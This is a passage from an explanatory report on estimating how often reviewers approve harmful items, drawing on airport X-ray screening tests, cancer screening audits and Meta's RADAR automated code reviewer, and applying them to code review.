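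Buser and colleagues advise airports to watch the average hit rate and, as it approaches 90%, to replace the images that screeners nearly always catch. This restores the differences between screeners' hit rates but makes comparisons over time harder. If the average falls from 91% to 84% after the replacement, the new images may be harder or the screeners may have become worse. Keeping some of the old images would help distinguish these explanations, at least until screeners learn to recognise them.

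### Testing the measure against real smuggled items

Validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to capture, here the detection of real threats. A measure can be consistent without being valid. For example, some screeners might be better than others at spotting projected images but no better at spotting real bombs.

Buser and colleagues checked validity using the airport's regular covert tests, in which a tester tries to get a real prohibited item past the checkpoint. They kept only tests in which the item was in a bag that went through cabin-baggage X-ray, which left 1,184 tests of about 470 screeners. For each test, they calculated the screener's hit rate on projected images in the six months before and after it. They then examined whether that rate predicted the test result, after allowing for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test.

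Screeners with higher projected hit rates did better on the covert tests. A projected hit rate one standard deviation higher raised the odds of finding the real item by nearly 50%, which would lift the average covert hit rate of 79% to about 85%. The projected hit rate is a useful but far from perfect guide to who is better at finding real threats. Earlier evidence was mixed. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe that found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one set of data and none in another.

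The difficulty of the test mattered much more than the screener's record. The odds of finding an item in the hardest of three grades were about an eighth of the odds in the easiest. If screeners found 90% of the easiest items, they would find only about 52% of the hardest. Hindsight may explain some of this difference, because the quality-control team reassessed the difficulty after each test and probably knew the result. Even so, a false-accept rate means little without a description of how hard the planted items were.

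Screeners found fewer real items than projected ones. Their covert hit rate of 79% corresponds to a false-accept rate of 21%, whereas a projected hit rate of 90% would suggest only 10%. Buser and colleagues think the projected images were easier on average, partly because some looked unrealistic. The gap may also exist because testers place items with some thought, while the software places them at random. Or it may reflect how the airport kept records. It noted only whether staff found the item, so a correct alarm followed by a careless hand search may have counted as a miss. Whatever the reason, projected hit rates are better for comparing screeners or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

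### Missing false alarms

Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms. The system gave them only a total count of the ordinary bags that screeners had rejected, and many of those rejections were correct, for example because a bag contained too large a bottle of liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can tell whether hit rates rose over the four years because screeners got better at recognising threats or because they were stopping more bags of every kind.

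Planting harmless items as well as harmful ones solves this. Systems that insert complete images of bags can include some that staff know to be safe, and every rejection of one of these is a false alarm. Systems that project threats onto images of passengers' bags cannot do this, because staff don't know whether a bag with nothing added is safe.

Planting harmless items also shows whether reviewers can recognise planted items. Cormier and Fobes designed such a check for the CTX 5000, a scanner that raises an alarm when it detects a possible explosive and leaves the screener to decide whether the alarm is real. They planned to insert some false alarms among the real ones and compare how often screeners called each kind suspicious. If screeners called the inserted ones suspicious more often, they could probably tell from the images which ones were planted. The same comparison would work wherever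 reviewers might learn to recognise planted items instead of harmful ones.

### Unrealistic images, familiar images and false reassurance

Riz à Porta and colleagues examined how often projected images look wrong. They first interviewed nine screeners about the flaws they had noticed at work. Then 51 other screeners rated a random sample of 600 projected images from 14 X-ray machines. Half the images came from summer and half from winter, because bag contents change with the seasons.

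| Problem | Share of images | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible flaw in the projection | 24% | A bomb appears to pass through the heel of a shoe, or floats at an odd angle |
| Unrealistic situation | 26% | A gun lies on top of a small purse, where nobody would try to hide it |
| At least one of the two | 34% | |

The researchers argue that projection still works, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic. That seems fair for comparing screeners, but less so for estimating a false-accept rate. Suppose screeners catch every unrealistic image and 79% of the realistic ones. With a third of the images unrealistic, their recorded hit rate would be 86%, and their false-accept rate would appear to be 14% instead of the 21% for realistic images. However, the raters were looking for flaws, so they may have noticed more of them than a screener would during a busy shift.

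Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that unrealistic images may also lead screeners to look for signs of projection instead of prohibited items. A screener who did this would have an excellent hit rate but be less likely to notice a real gun. None of the nine screeners interviewed, however, had noticed a noise or a delay from the computer when a projected image appeared.

Screeners also become familiar with the images. The average screener at Buser and colleagues' airport saw about 690 insertions a year, drawn from two libraries with roughly 500 objects between them, and so saw each object about 1.4 times a year. The airport had to replace only a tenth of its images annually, so most objects would reappear the next year. The stored picture of an object stayed the same each time, although the bag and position changed. Cormier and Fobes had worried about this in 1996 because their library was small,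 and they planned to test whether screeners recognised repeated images. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise in hit rates came from familiarity and how much from skill.

The feedback message causes a different problem. When a screener presses the button and the system reports that no image was projected, the screener may conclude that the bag is safe, even though a real bomb would produce the same message. The rules require staff to inspect the bag further, but a screener who already believes it is safe may not pass on much concern. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests, so that screeners come to expect that a suspicious object could be a real threat when no image was projected.

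Projection also raises the share of bags that seem to contain a threat, and people find a larger share of threats when threats are more common. Part of its purpose is to keep screeners alert in this way. But the hit rate is measured while screeners are being tested, and they might do worse if the testing stopped.

Test results are useful only if they reach the people who need them. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found in 2016 that some airports had not reported test data on screeners' ability to identify prohibited items over fiscal years 2009 to 2014. In a related report, GAO partly attributed the gaps in projection data to incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security at US airports, could therefore make only limited use of the data to improve training. TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

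### Why a failed covert test is not one reviewer's false accept

The most alarming figures in airport security come from covert tests. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, cite a news report for their statement that baggage screeners have miss rates as high as 95%. The number appears to come from press coverage of a 2015 covert test by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA. The official results are classified, so the public cannot check the number. But published descriptions of the test show that the number was not a miss rate for people reading X-ray images of bags.

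The test concerned body scanners, which look for objects under passengers' clothing. Bumgardner (2019) explains in *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations* that the auditors wanted to know how well the scanners, their automatic detection software and the officers worked. John Roth, the inspector general at the time, told Congress in *TSA* (Roth, 2015) that his auditors had tested eight airports to judge "the system as a whole". He listed failures of technology and procedures as well as human error, and said that some layers of security were missing.

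In 2017 the inspector general's staff tested 20 airports and again found problems with people, equipment and procedures. According to International Airport Review, an unnamed source told ABC News that the failure rate was about 80%. The most recent audit ended with a final report on November 1, 2025, but no failure rate is public. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (2026), the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and restricted it to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. In March 2026 the recommendations were still officially unresolved.

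Reports about that audit show why the cause of a failure matters. In July 2025 the department had begun letting passengers keep their shoes on. *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*, a 2026 statement from the office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, cites press reports that certain body scanners "can't scan shoes". If so, an officer could have watched the screen perfectly and still let through a bomb in a shoe, and retraining that officer would not help.

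A made-up example shows how far apart the two rates can be. Testers carry 100 prohibited items through a checkpoint. The scanner fails to show 40 of them and shows the other 60 to the officer, who misses 12. Colleagues search the 48 people or bags that the officer stopped, and overlook 8 items. Of the 100 items, 60 get through.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the checkpoint | (40 + 12 + 8) / 100 | 60% |
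| False-accept rate of the officer | 12 / 60 | 20% |

The officer's rate uses only the items that the officer had a chance to see, so calculating it from covert tests requires a record of where each item got through, as well as whether it did. The same applies when a software team tests its entire release process by planting a harmful change. If the change never reached a reviewer, or the reviewer's screen hid the relevant file, its release was a failure of the process but not a false accept.

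Covert tests are also too rare to rate individual screeners. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study had an average of 2.5 tests each over four years, compared with hundreds of projected images every six months. A screener who misses one of two items has a measured false-accept rate of 50%, but the true rate could be almost anything. In 2005 GAO similarly concluded that the TSA's test results were an indicator of performance but could not serve as the only measure of any airport or screener.

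Airports have good reason to use both methods. Projection provides enough cases to compare screeners, but it tests only how well they read the image. Covert tests are few and expensive, but because they use real objects, they can also reveal when a scanner fails to detect an object or a hand search misses it.

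## Measuring by checking again and by tracing what got through

Planted threats test reviewers only on the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant. To learn about the harm that actually reaches reviewers, an organisation can have two people independently judge every real item, re-examine a random sample of accepted items, or wait for harm to appear and trace it back to the approval. Cancer screening programmes use all three methods.

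### Two radiologists for every mammogram

In Norway's screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray) and score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a score of 2 or more, they discuss the case and decide whether to call the woman back for further tests.

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women for two years after screening. Some had an interval cancer, which is a cancer found between screenings.

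| Cancers | Number |
|---|---|
| Found at screening, both radiologists had flagged the mammogram | 2,327 |
| Found at screening, only one had flagged it | 697 |
| Interval cancer, neither had flagged the mammogram | 735 |
| Interval cancer, at least one had flagged it but the discussion dismissed it | 117 |
| Interval cancer, further tests had cleared the woman | 59 |

For 23% of the cancers found at screening, one of the two radiologists had passed the case. A British audit by Batohi, Rahim and colleagues (2013), *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography*, found a share of only 8.5% (57 of 670). The 117 dismissed cases are a reason to record each reviewer's decision before the two talk, because discussion can overrule the reviewer who was right.

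### Estimating what both reviewers missed

A reviewer who reports 20 faults may have found 80% of 25 or 20% of 100. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, explain that you cannot tell these cases apart from one reviewer's counts. With a second reviewer, you can estimate the total number of faults.

Suppose there are *N* faults. Reviewer A finds *n*₁ of them, reviewer B finds *n*₂, and *m* faults are on both lists. If B is just as likely to find a fault that A found as one that A missed, then B's share of A's faults should be about the same as B's share of all faults:

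*m* / *n*₁ ≈ *n*₂ / *N*

Rearranging gives

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

If reviewer A finds 20 faults, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, there are about 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 faults in total. Together they found 25, so neither found the remaining 5 or so. A missed about a third of the 30, and B missed about half.

A's miss rate can be calculated more directly as the share of faults on B's list that A missed, here 5 out of 15. The same calculation gives a false-accept rate if the reviewers list harmful changes instead of faults. Someone still has to confirm that the listed changes are harmful, but that is far less work than labelling every change. The result is imprecise when the lists are short. With only 15 faults on B's list, A's true miss rate could plausibly be from 15% to 58%.

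Ecologists use this method, capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports that the method's first use in software used planted faults as the marked animals. Critics objected that planted faults were much easier to find than real ones, and a later version used a second tester instead of planted faults.

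Sometimes nobody can tell whether two reviewers found the same fault. Gadrich and Katriel show that the number of faults each reviewer found in each item is then enough:

A's hit rate ≈ covariance of the two reviewers' counts / B's average count

The covariance measures how much the two counts rise and fall together. The formula assumes that faults occur at random across items, following a Poisson distribution. If some changes are much more fault-prone than others, which seems likely for code, both counts will be high for those changes, and the formula will make both reviewers look better than they are. Matching the faults is safer where possible.

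An easier option is to ask reviewers what share of the faults they think they found. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) reports a trial of this with 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom. The median error in the resulting estimates of the number of faults was zero. Overestimates and underestimates balanced out, so the result is more encouraging for a team's average than for any one engineer's estimate.

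### Why the two-reviewer estimate is usually too favourable

The estimate assumes that B is equally likely to miss a fault whether or not A missed it. In practice, some faults are harder for everyone to find. Suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy faults and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. The reviewers never talk to each other.

| | Easy faults | Hard faults | Total |
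|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by A | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Found by B | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Found by both | 16.2 | 0.2 | 16.4 |

The formula gives 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24 faults instead of 40. A's miss rate appears to be 18% when it is actually 50%. Faults that neither reviewer could recognise, such as a breach of a medical coding rule that neither knows, do not affect the estimate.

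The Norwegian data allow a rough test of the formula. Rearranged, it estimates the number of cancers missed by both radiologists as (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both. The estimate is highest, at about 52, if the 697 cancers found by only one radiologist are split evenly between the two. But 735 cancers appeared within two years of two negative readings, though many were probably not visible at the time of those readings. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists who knew about an interval cancer looked back at the earlier mammogram and could see 20–25% of the cancers. That would be roughly 150 to 180 of the 735, about three times the formula's estimate.

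| Cancers that count as missed by both | Average radiologist's miss rate |
|---|---|
| 52, from the formula | 13% |
| 150–180, visible in hindsight | About 16% |
| All 735 | 29% |

Hindsight may have made some cancers seem more visible than they were. But the next screening found another 1,650 cancers in women with two negative readings, and some of those may have been visible too.

Briand and colleagues tested the method on software documents with known defects, which professionals at a NASA centre had inspected. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the underestimates could be large. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimated the remaining faults, and they proposed a correction based on past experience.

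Few teams can spare four reviewers for every change, so it is best to treat a two-reviewer false-accept rate as a minimum. An exception is a pair of reviewers with different specialties. If A looks only for security flaws and B only for slow code, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will overestimate the number of faults.

### Planted targets instead of a second reader

Double reading also takes twice the work. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether the extra time would be better spent on catch trials, which are extra images that always contain a target. This seemed plausible because earlier research had found that two searchers tend to miss the same targets.

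Participants, mostly students, looked for a rotated letter T in visual noise. The T appeared in 4% of the ordinary images. Under double screening, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. Under the catch-trial system, only one person searched each ordinary image. The time this saved went into catch trials, which raised the share of images containing a T to 44%. Participants knew about the catch trials and learned after each one whether they had been right. Other people then reviewed every ordinary image that a searcher had flagged.

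Chen and Howe put the odds at about 9 to 1 that the hit rate was higher with catch trials, 6 to 1 that the false-alarm rate was higher, and only about 3 to 1 that sensitivity (d′) was better. In a second experiment, which used fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours, the hit rate probably rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and there was no sign of better sensitivity. The catch trials had mainly made people more willing to report a target, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

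The system with catch trials also gave each flagged image two chances of confirmation, because a second reviewer saw any image that the first had rejected. This difference was unrelated to planting and could have raised both hits and false alarms. Even so, the experiment supports the concern, familiar from airports, that reviewers may miss more once the planting stops.

### Rechecking a sample of accepted items

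A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, which a technologist examines under a microscope for signs of cancer or its early stages. US regulations, as published in the eCFR, require a supervisor or an experienced technologist to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that technologists call negative before those patients get their results. The selection is random but must include some patients at higher risk. Including them helps to find errors, but a laboratory that wants an unbiased miss rate has to analyse them separately.

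*Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* estimates how many positives were missed by multiplying the share of rechecked negatives that turn out positive by the total number of negatives. It then divides that estimate by all positives, caught and missed, to get the share missed.

Ines, the reviewer from the first example, approved 970 changes, 6 of them harmful, and rejected 4 harmful ones, so her true false-accept rate is 60%. If a perfect checker re-examines a random 10% of her approvals, more than half the time those 97 changes will include none of the 6, and her estimated rate will be 0%. If they include one, the estimate will be 10 harmful approvals and a false-accept rate of 10/14, or 71%. For 20 reviewers like Ines together, the checker would re-examine 1,940 approvals and find about 12 harmful ones, which gives a much steadier estimate.

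Real checkers also miss things. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports that most US laboratories that rescreen claim to catch well over 95% of abnormal smears, while large blinded studies find a rate of around 80%. The paper attributes the gap to misses in the second screening, which in an earlier study found only 30% of the abnormal smears that the first had missed, and none of those with more serious abnormalities. If a laboratory caught 800 of 1,000 abnormal smears, then rescreened every negative and found 30% of the other 200, it would know of 860 abnormal smears and report a hit rate of 93%, when the true rate was 80%.

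The remedy is to do the extra check first. At McGill University Health Center in Montreal, technologists took a quick look at 51,792 smears, spending 45 to 90 seconds on each. A different technologist then examined each smear fully without knowing the first result, and pathologists decided every case that either had called abnormal. Because the quick look covered all the smears, including the abnormal ones that the full examination caught, the laboratory could measure how much the quick look missed and correct for it:

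corrected miss rate = apparent miss rate of the full examination / hit rate of the quick look

Suppose pathologists confirm 900 abnormal smears, of which the full examination found 800 and the quick look found 500. The full examination seems to have missed 100 of 900, or 11%. Dividing that by the quick look's hit rate of 500/900, or 56%, gives a corrected miss rate of 20%. This is equivalent to the two-reviewer estimate, since the full examination missed 100 of the 500 smears that the quick look found. It therefore has the same weakness when faults are hard for everyone to find.

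By this method, the laboratory's technologists missed 15% of abnormal smears in the first eight months and 12% in the next eight. Individual miss rates ranged from 0% to 36%, but some technologists had read only a few hundred smears, of which perhaps ten would be abnormal.

Renshaw and colleagues also tested whether a technologist's abnormal rate, the share of smears called abnormal, could stand in for the hit rate. This is like judging code reviewers by how often they reject changes. The correlation between the two rates was 0.83 when the laboratory caught 85% of abnormal smears, 0.28 when it caught 88%, and about zero in a subgroup of technologists who caught 95%. A very low rejection rate may therefore help identify a weak reviewer on a weak team, but rejection rates are of little use for identifying the best reviewers on a good team.

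Laboratories can also give everyone a fixed test. The US federal regulation *Cytology; gynecologic examinations* provides for test sets of 10 and 20 slides. Such tests are too short to measure a miss rate. Even if half of a 20-slide set were abnormal, a technologist who misses 20% of abnormal slides would have an 11% chance of missing none. Preparing a longer set takes a lot of expert time. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) notes that a panel of radiologists may have to settle the right answers, and that radiologists find it surprisingly hard to agree that a normal chest X-ray is normal.

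### Tracing harm back to the approval

The third method starts with a known harm and works back to earlier reviews. When a US laboratory finds a serious abnormality, it must re-examine any normal smears from the same patient over the previous five years that it still has. For breast cancer, researchers usually count every interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next, as a miss. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this count for a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. Double reading missed 26% of cancers, compared with 20% for AI-supported reading.

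By the same count, the Norwegian programme missed 23% of cancers. If only 20–25% of its interval cancers were visible at screening, it missed 6% or 7% of the cancers that anyone could have seen. This lower figure is closer to a false-accept rate than the 23%, which describes the whole screening programme.

Evidence from cervical screening is similar. According to *Risk factors of cervical cancer after a negative cytological diagnosis*, 399 of 1,460 invasive cancers in Poland (27%) followed a normal smear result within three years. Some of those smears may have been read correctly, if the sample contained no abnormal cells or the disease developed later. *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives* describes a review of 61 negative smears from women who later had cervical cancer. Two were unusable, and only 16 of the other 59 showed anything abnormal.

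Somebody who knows about the cancer may see warning signs on a slide that were not obvious before. In the Polish audit reported in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023), three pathologists therefore re-read each suspect slide independently, with two other slides mixed in for each one. After an incident, a software team can similarly give the change that caused it, mixed with several harmless ones, to reviewers who have not heard about the incident. If none of them rejects the harmful change, the original reviewer probably had little chance of catching it.

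Tracing gives a minimum false-accept rate when a team also knows how many harmful changes its reviewers rejected. If 12 incidents trace back to changes that a reviewer could have caught, and reviewers rejected 28 confirmed harmful changes over the same period, the rate is at least 12/40, or 30%. This is a minimum because some harm will not have appeared yet and other harm never gets linked to a change. The CrowdStrike mismatch did no damage for months.

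### Meta's automated reviewer

Software companies often treat incidents and reverts (changes undone after they have gone in) as signs of harm. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports both for RADAR, a system that approves some changes without a human reviewer. Meta built RADAR because people could not keep up. Changes per developer rose 51%, with AI agents behind more than 80% of that rise, and significant lines per change roughly doubled in the same year. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

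Most changes that enter RADAR must pass a series of checks:

1. Eligibility rules exclude open-source code, code under financial-reporting rules and other sensitive areas. Some AI tools also need a 60-day record with no incidents.
2. A machine-learning model scores the risk that the change will cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify. For AI-written changes, the limit is usually the safest 20%, or 50% for tools with a good record.
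3. A language model reads the code. It must classify every part of the change as safe, for example as the removal of unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
4. Automated validation, such as tests, must succeed.

Changes that fail go to a person. RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

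RADAR receives the changes least likely to cause harm, so these figures do not show that it reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes might catch 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes cause incidents. The 1,000 flagged changes would include 60 of them, a rate of 6%, and the other 9,000 would include 40, a rate of 0.44%. The flagged changes would cause incidents at almost 14 times the rate of the rest, even if the same person reviewed every change with equal care. RADAR's other checks make its share of the changes even safer.

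A worse reviewer could have a lower incident rate if a smaller share of the changes it reviews are harmful. Suppose 2% of the changes people review are harmful and people approve a quarter of those. Then 0.5% of the changes they review are escapes. If 0.02% of the changes RADAR reviews are harmful and it approves half of those, its escape rate is 0.01%, a fiftieth of the human rate, although its false-accept rate is twice as high.

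Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, that developers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that some reverts are only precautions. The figures do support a narrower claim, that Meta could let many low-risk changes skip human review with few visible problems. To compare RADAR with people, Meta could take changes that RADAR is ready to approve and send a random half to human reviewers instead. But incidents would be so rare in both halves that the test would need a huge number of changes. Meta would need far fewer if it gave RADAR and the human reviewers the same set of known harmful changes.

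### What each method can estimate

| Method | Can estimate | Cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Planting harmful items | The false-accept rate for the kinds of harm planted, and the false-reject rate if harmless items are planted too | Prevalence, or the false-accept rate for other kinds of harm |
| Fixed test set | How reviewers compare on the same cases | How they perform in their normal queue |
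| Second independent reading | Usually a minimum for prevalence and for each reviewer's false-accept rate | Harm that neither reviewer can recognise |
| Rechecking a sample of accepted items | Roughly how many harmful items got through, usually too low because the checker misses some | The checker's own miss rate, or the false-reject rate |
| Tracing harm back | A minimum number of escapes, and how much damage they did | Harm that nobody noticed or linked to a change, or the false-reject rate |
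| Comparing incident or revert rates | How much visible trouble each group of changes caused | Which reviewer is better, unless chance decided who reviewed what |

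## Allowing for the rarity of harmful changes

People miss a larger share of harmful items when those items are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A false-accept rate therefore holds only for the prevalence at which it was measured. A reviewer who does well on a test set where half the changes are harmful may do much worse in a real queue where 1% are. Nearly all the evidence comes from people searching pictures, so it is unclear how far the effect applies to code.

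### Misses at low prevalence

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and raised fewer false alarms.

Trained professionals are affected too. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that new airport officers missed more threats when threats were rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) had radiologists read 100 mammograms in a laboratory, half of them showing cancer, and slipped the same 100 into a hospital's normal workload over many months, so that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in the normal workload, more than double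 the share in the laboratory. Wolfe suggests that low prevalence may cause perhaps half of all misses in screening. That may be too high, because a laboratory session differs from a working day in more than prevalence. An earlier study by Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy.

Misses can rise much further when a target is extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches by players of Airport Scanner, a smartphone game with 78 prohibited items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The relationship was logarithmic, so each halving of an item's frequency lowered the share found by about the same number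 of percentage points.

### Why people miss rare targets

The best-supported explanation is that people want more evidence before they report something they rarely see. In signal detection terms, their criterion shifts while their sensitivity stays the same. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a prevalence of 1–30% with one of 40–60%. At low prevalence, the criterion moved towards "no target" by 1.8 standard deviations across participants (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity changed by 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

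The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that some weak results were never published. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The direction of the shift is much more certain. The shift even reverses when targets are very common. Wolfe and Van Wert found more false alarms when 98% of simulated bags contained a target, according to an abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010).

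The criterion shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn not to expect a target. Code reviewers seldom find out whether an approval was right, so their criterion may shift less than it did in those experiments.

People may also stop searching too early. When targets are rare, they decide faster that a picture has none. In Peltier and Becker's study of 141 students, those who spent longer on target-free pictures were much more accurate at low prevalence (a correlation of 0.79). But haste doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because making people slow down generally doesn't solve it.

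In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff attributed missed rare targets to habit. Someone who has pressed the "no target" key hundreds of times may press it again a moment before noticing the target. They let half of their 20 participants correct the previous answer.

| Prevalence | Misses without corrections | Misses with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
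| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the effect disappears when people can correct themselves. But misses still rose from 4% to 10%, and a study of ten people is too small to rule out a real increase. Peltier and Becker report that neither they nor another group could reproduce the result. Habit is also a less likely cause of errors in code review, where a decision usually takes minutes and the reviewer can often withdraw an approval before the change goes in.

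The newest explanation for why people miss rare targets is mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the statistical comparisons, once the model included mind wandering, adding prevalence did little to help predict errors.

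Two results make it hard to accept that mind wandering explains most of the effect. The 10% group clearly reported more mind wandering only after displays that contained a T. Attention should not drift more when a target is present, so finding or missing the T may have influenced people's answers. Mind wandering also made people slower to decide that a display had no target, whereas low prevalence makes them faster. Dewis and colleagues think that prevalence probably has a direct effect as well.

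### Attempts to reduce the effect

Most remedies have failed. Chen and Howe report that, in difficult searches, neither forcing people to take longer nor showing them one half of the picture before the other reduced misses. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) say that eye trackers did not help, even when they showed people which areas they had not yet looked at. A 2007 study by Wolfe and others found that pairs of searchers missed as many targets as the better searcher alone, but a later study of mammogram searches found that pairs missed fewer.

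The same 2007 study had more success with bursts of frequent targets. Volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images of bags, 2% of which contained a weapon. Interspersed among these, they also searched 10 bursts of 40 images, half with a weapon, and got feedback only during the bursts. They then missed no more weapons at 2% prevalence than at 50%, but they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. Two later studies, of laboratory staff reading cervical smears and of new airport officers, found that bursts also improved sensitivity. But Chen and Howe note that the benefit wears off within a few dozen images.

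False feedback also reduces misses only by raising false alarms. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, told volunteers searching mammograms that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%, whatever their real score. They missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but they raised more false alarms and were no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. When the researchers gave false feedback about both kinds of error, false alarms rose and misses did not fall. Honest instructions that stressed the medical importance of the task worked better than false feedback, and volunteers who received them missed fewer cancers. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people search for letters but not for cancers.

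Rewarding people for finding rare targets has had mixed results. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) gave people points towards a £25 lottery for finding any of three targets. People found rare targets faster and missed fewer of them when those targets earned more points, but prevalence still influenced their performance more than the points did. Of the earlier studies the paper cites, one found that rewards restored detection of rare targets, and two had contradictory findings.

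The most promising results come from probe trials, which are extra displays that always contain a target. Threat image projection is a version already in use. In one of four experiments by Becker and colleagues, 81 students looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary displays. The researchers scattered 50 probes among those displays, 80% containing one letter and 20% the other. The hit rates below cover only the ordinary displays.

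| | Letter in 80% of probes | Letter in 20% of probes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all displays, without probes | 10% | 10% |
| Share of all displays, with probes | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| Hit rate without probes | 70.5% | 66.9% |
| Hit rate with probes | 78.9% | 69.9% |

The three-point gain for the less common letter could be due to chance. In another experiment, there was no gain for a letter that never appeared in the probes. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the probes.

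False alarms did not increase, and Becker and colleagues think probes may improve sensitivity. But the false alarm rate stayed below 2% with or without probes, so a change in the criterion would have been hard to detect. Chen and Howe used a harder search with a much larger share of catch trials, and those trials mainly shifted the criterion.

Becker and colleagues also tested whether probes work because of the feedback they provide. Students benefited from probes even without feedback, so the researchers concluded that probes help mainly by making targets seem more common. This effect helps people catch threats but complicates measurement.

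### Correcting a measured rate for seeding

Planting harmful changes probably makes reviewers better at catching that kind of change, so the measured false-accept rate will be too low for a queue with no planting. If *p* is the natural prevalence and *s* is the share of the queue that consists of planted harmful changes, then

prevalence with planting = *p* + *s*(1 − *p*)

If 1% of changes are naturally harmful, planting more at 3%, a typical rate for airports, raises the prevalence to about 4%. A test set in which half the changes are harmful raises it to 50%. If code reviewers responded as Wolfe's volunteers did in 2005, a study at 50% prevalence would report a false-accept rate of 7%, but reviewers would approve 30% of the harmful changes in the real queue.

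One way to correct for this is to plant harmful changes at two different rates and compare the false-accept rates. Here is a made-up example for a team where 1% of changes are harmful before any are planted.

| | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted share of the queue | 3% | 15% |
| Total prevalence | 4% | 16% |
| Changes reviewed | 6,667 | 1,333 |
| Planted changes approved | 56 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
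| False-accept rate | 28% | 20% |

The false-accept rate rose by 8 points when prevalence fell to a quarter of its earlier level, from 16% to 4%. If the relationship is logarithmic, as in the Airport Scanner data, another fall to a quarter, from 4% to 1%, adds another 8 points. The estimate for the real queue is then 36%. For other prevalences, the formula is

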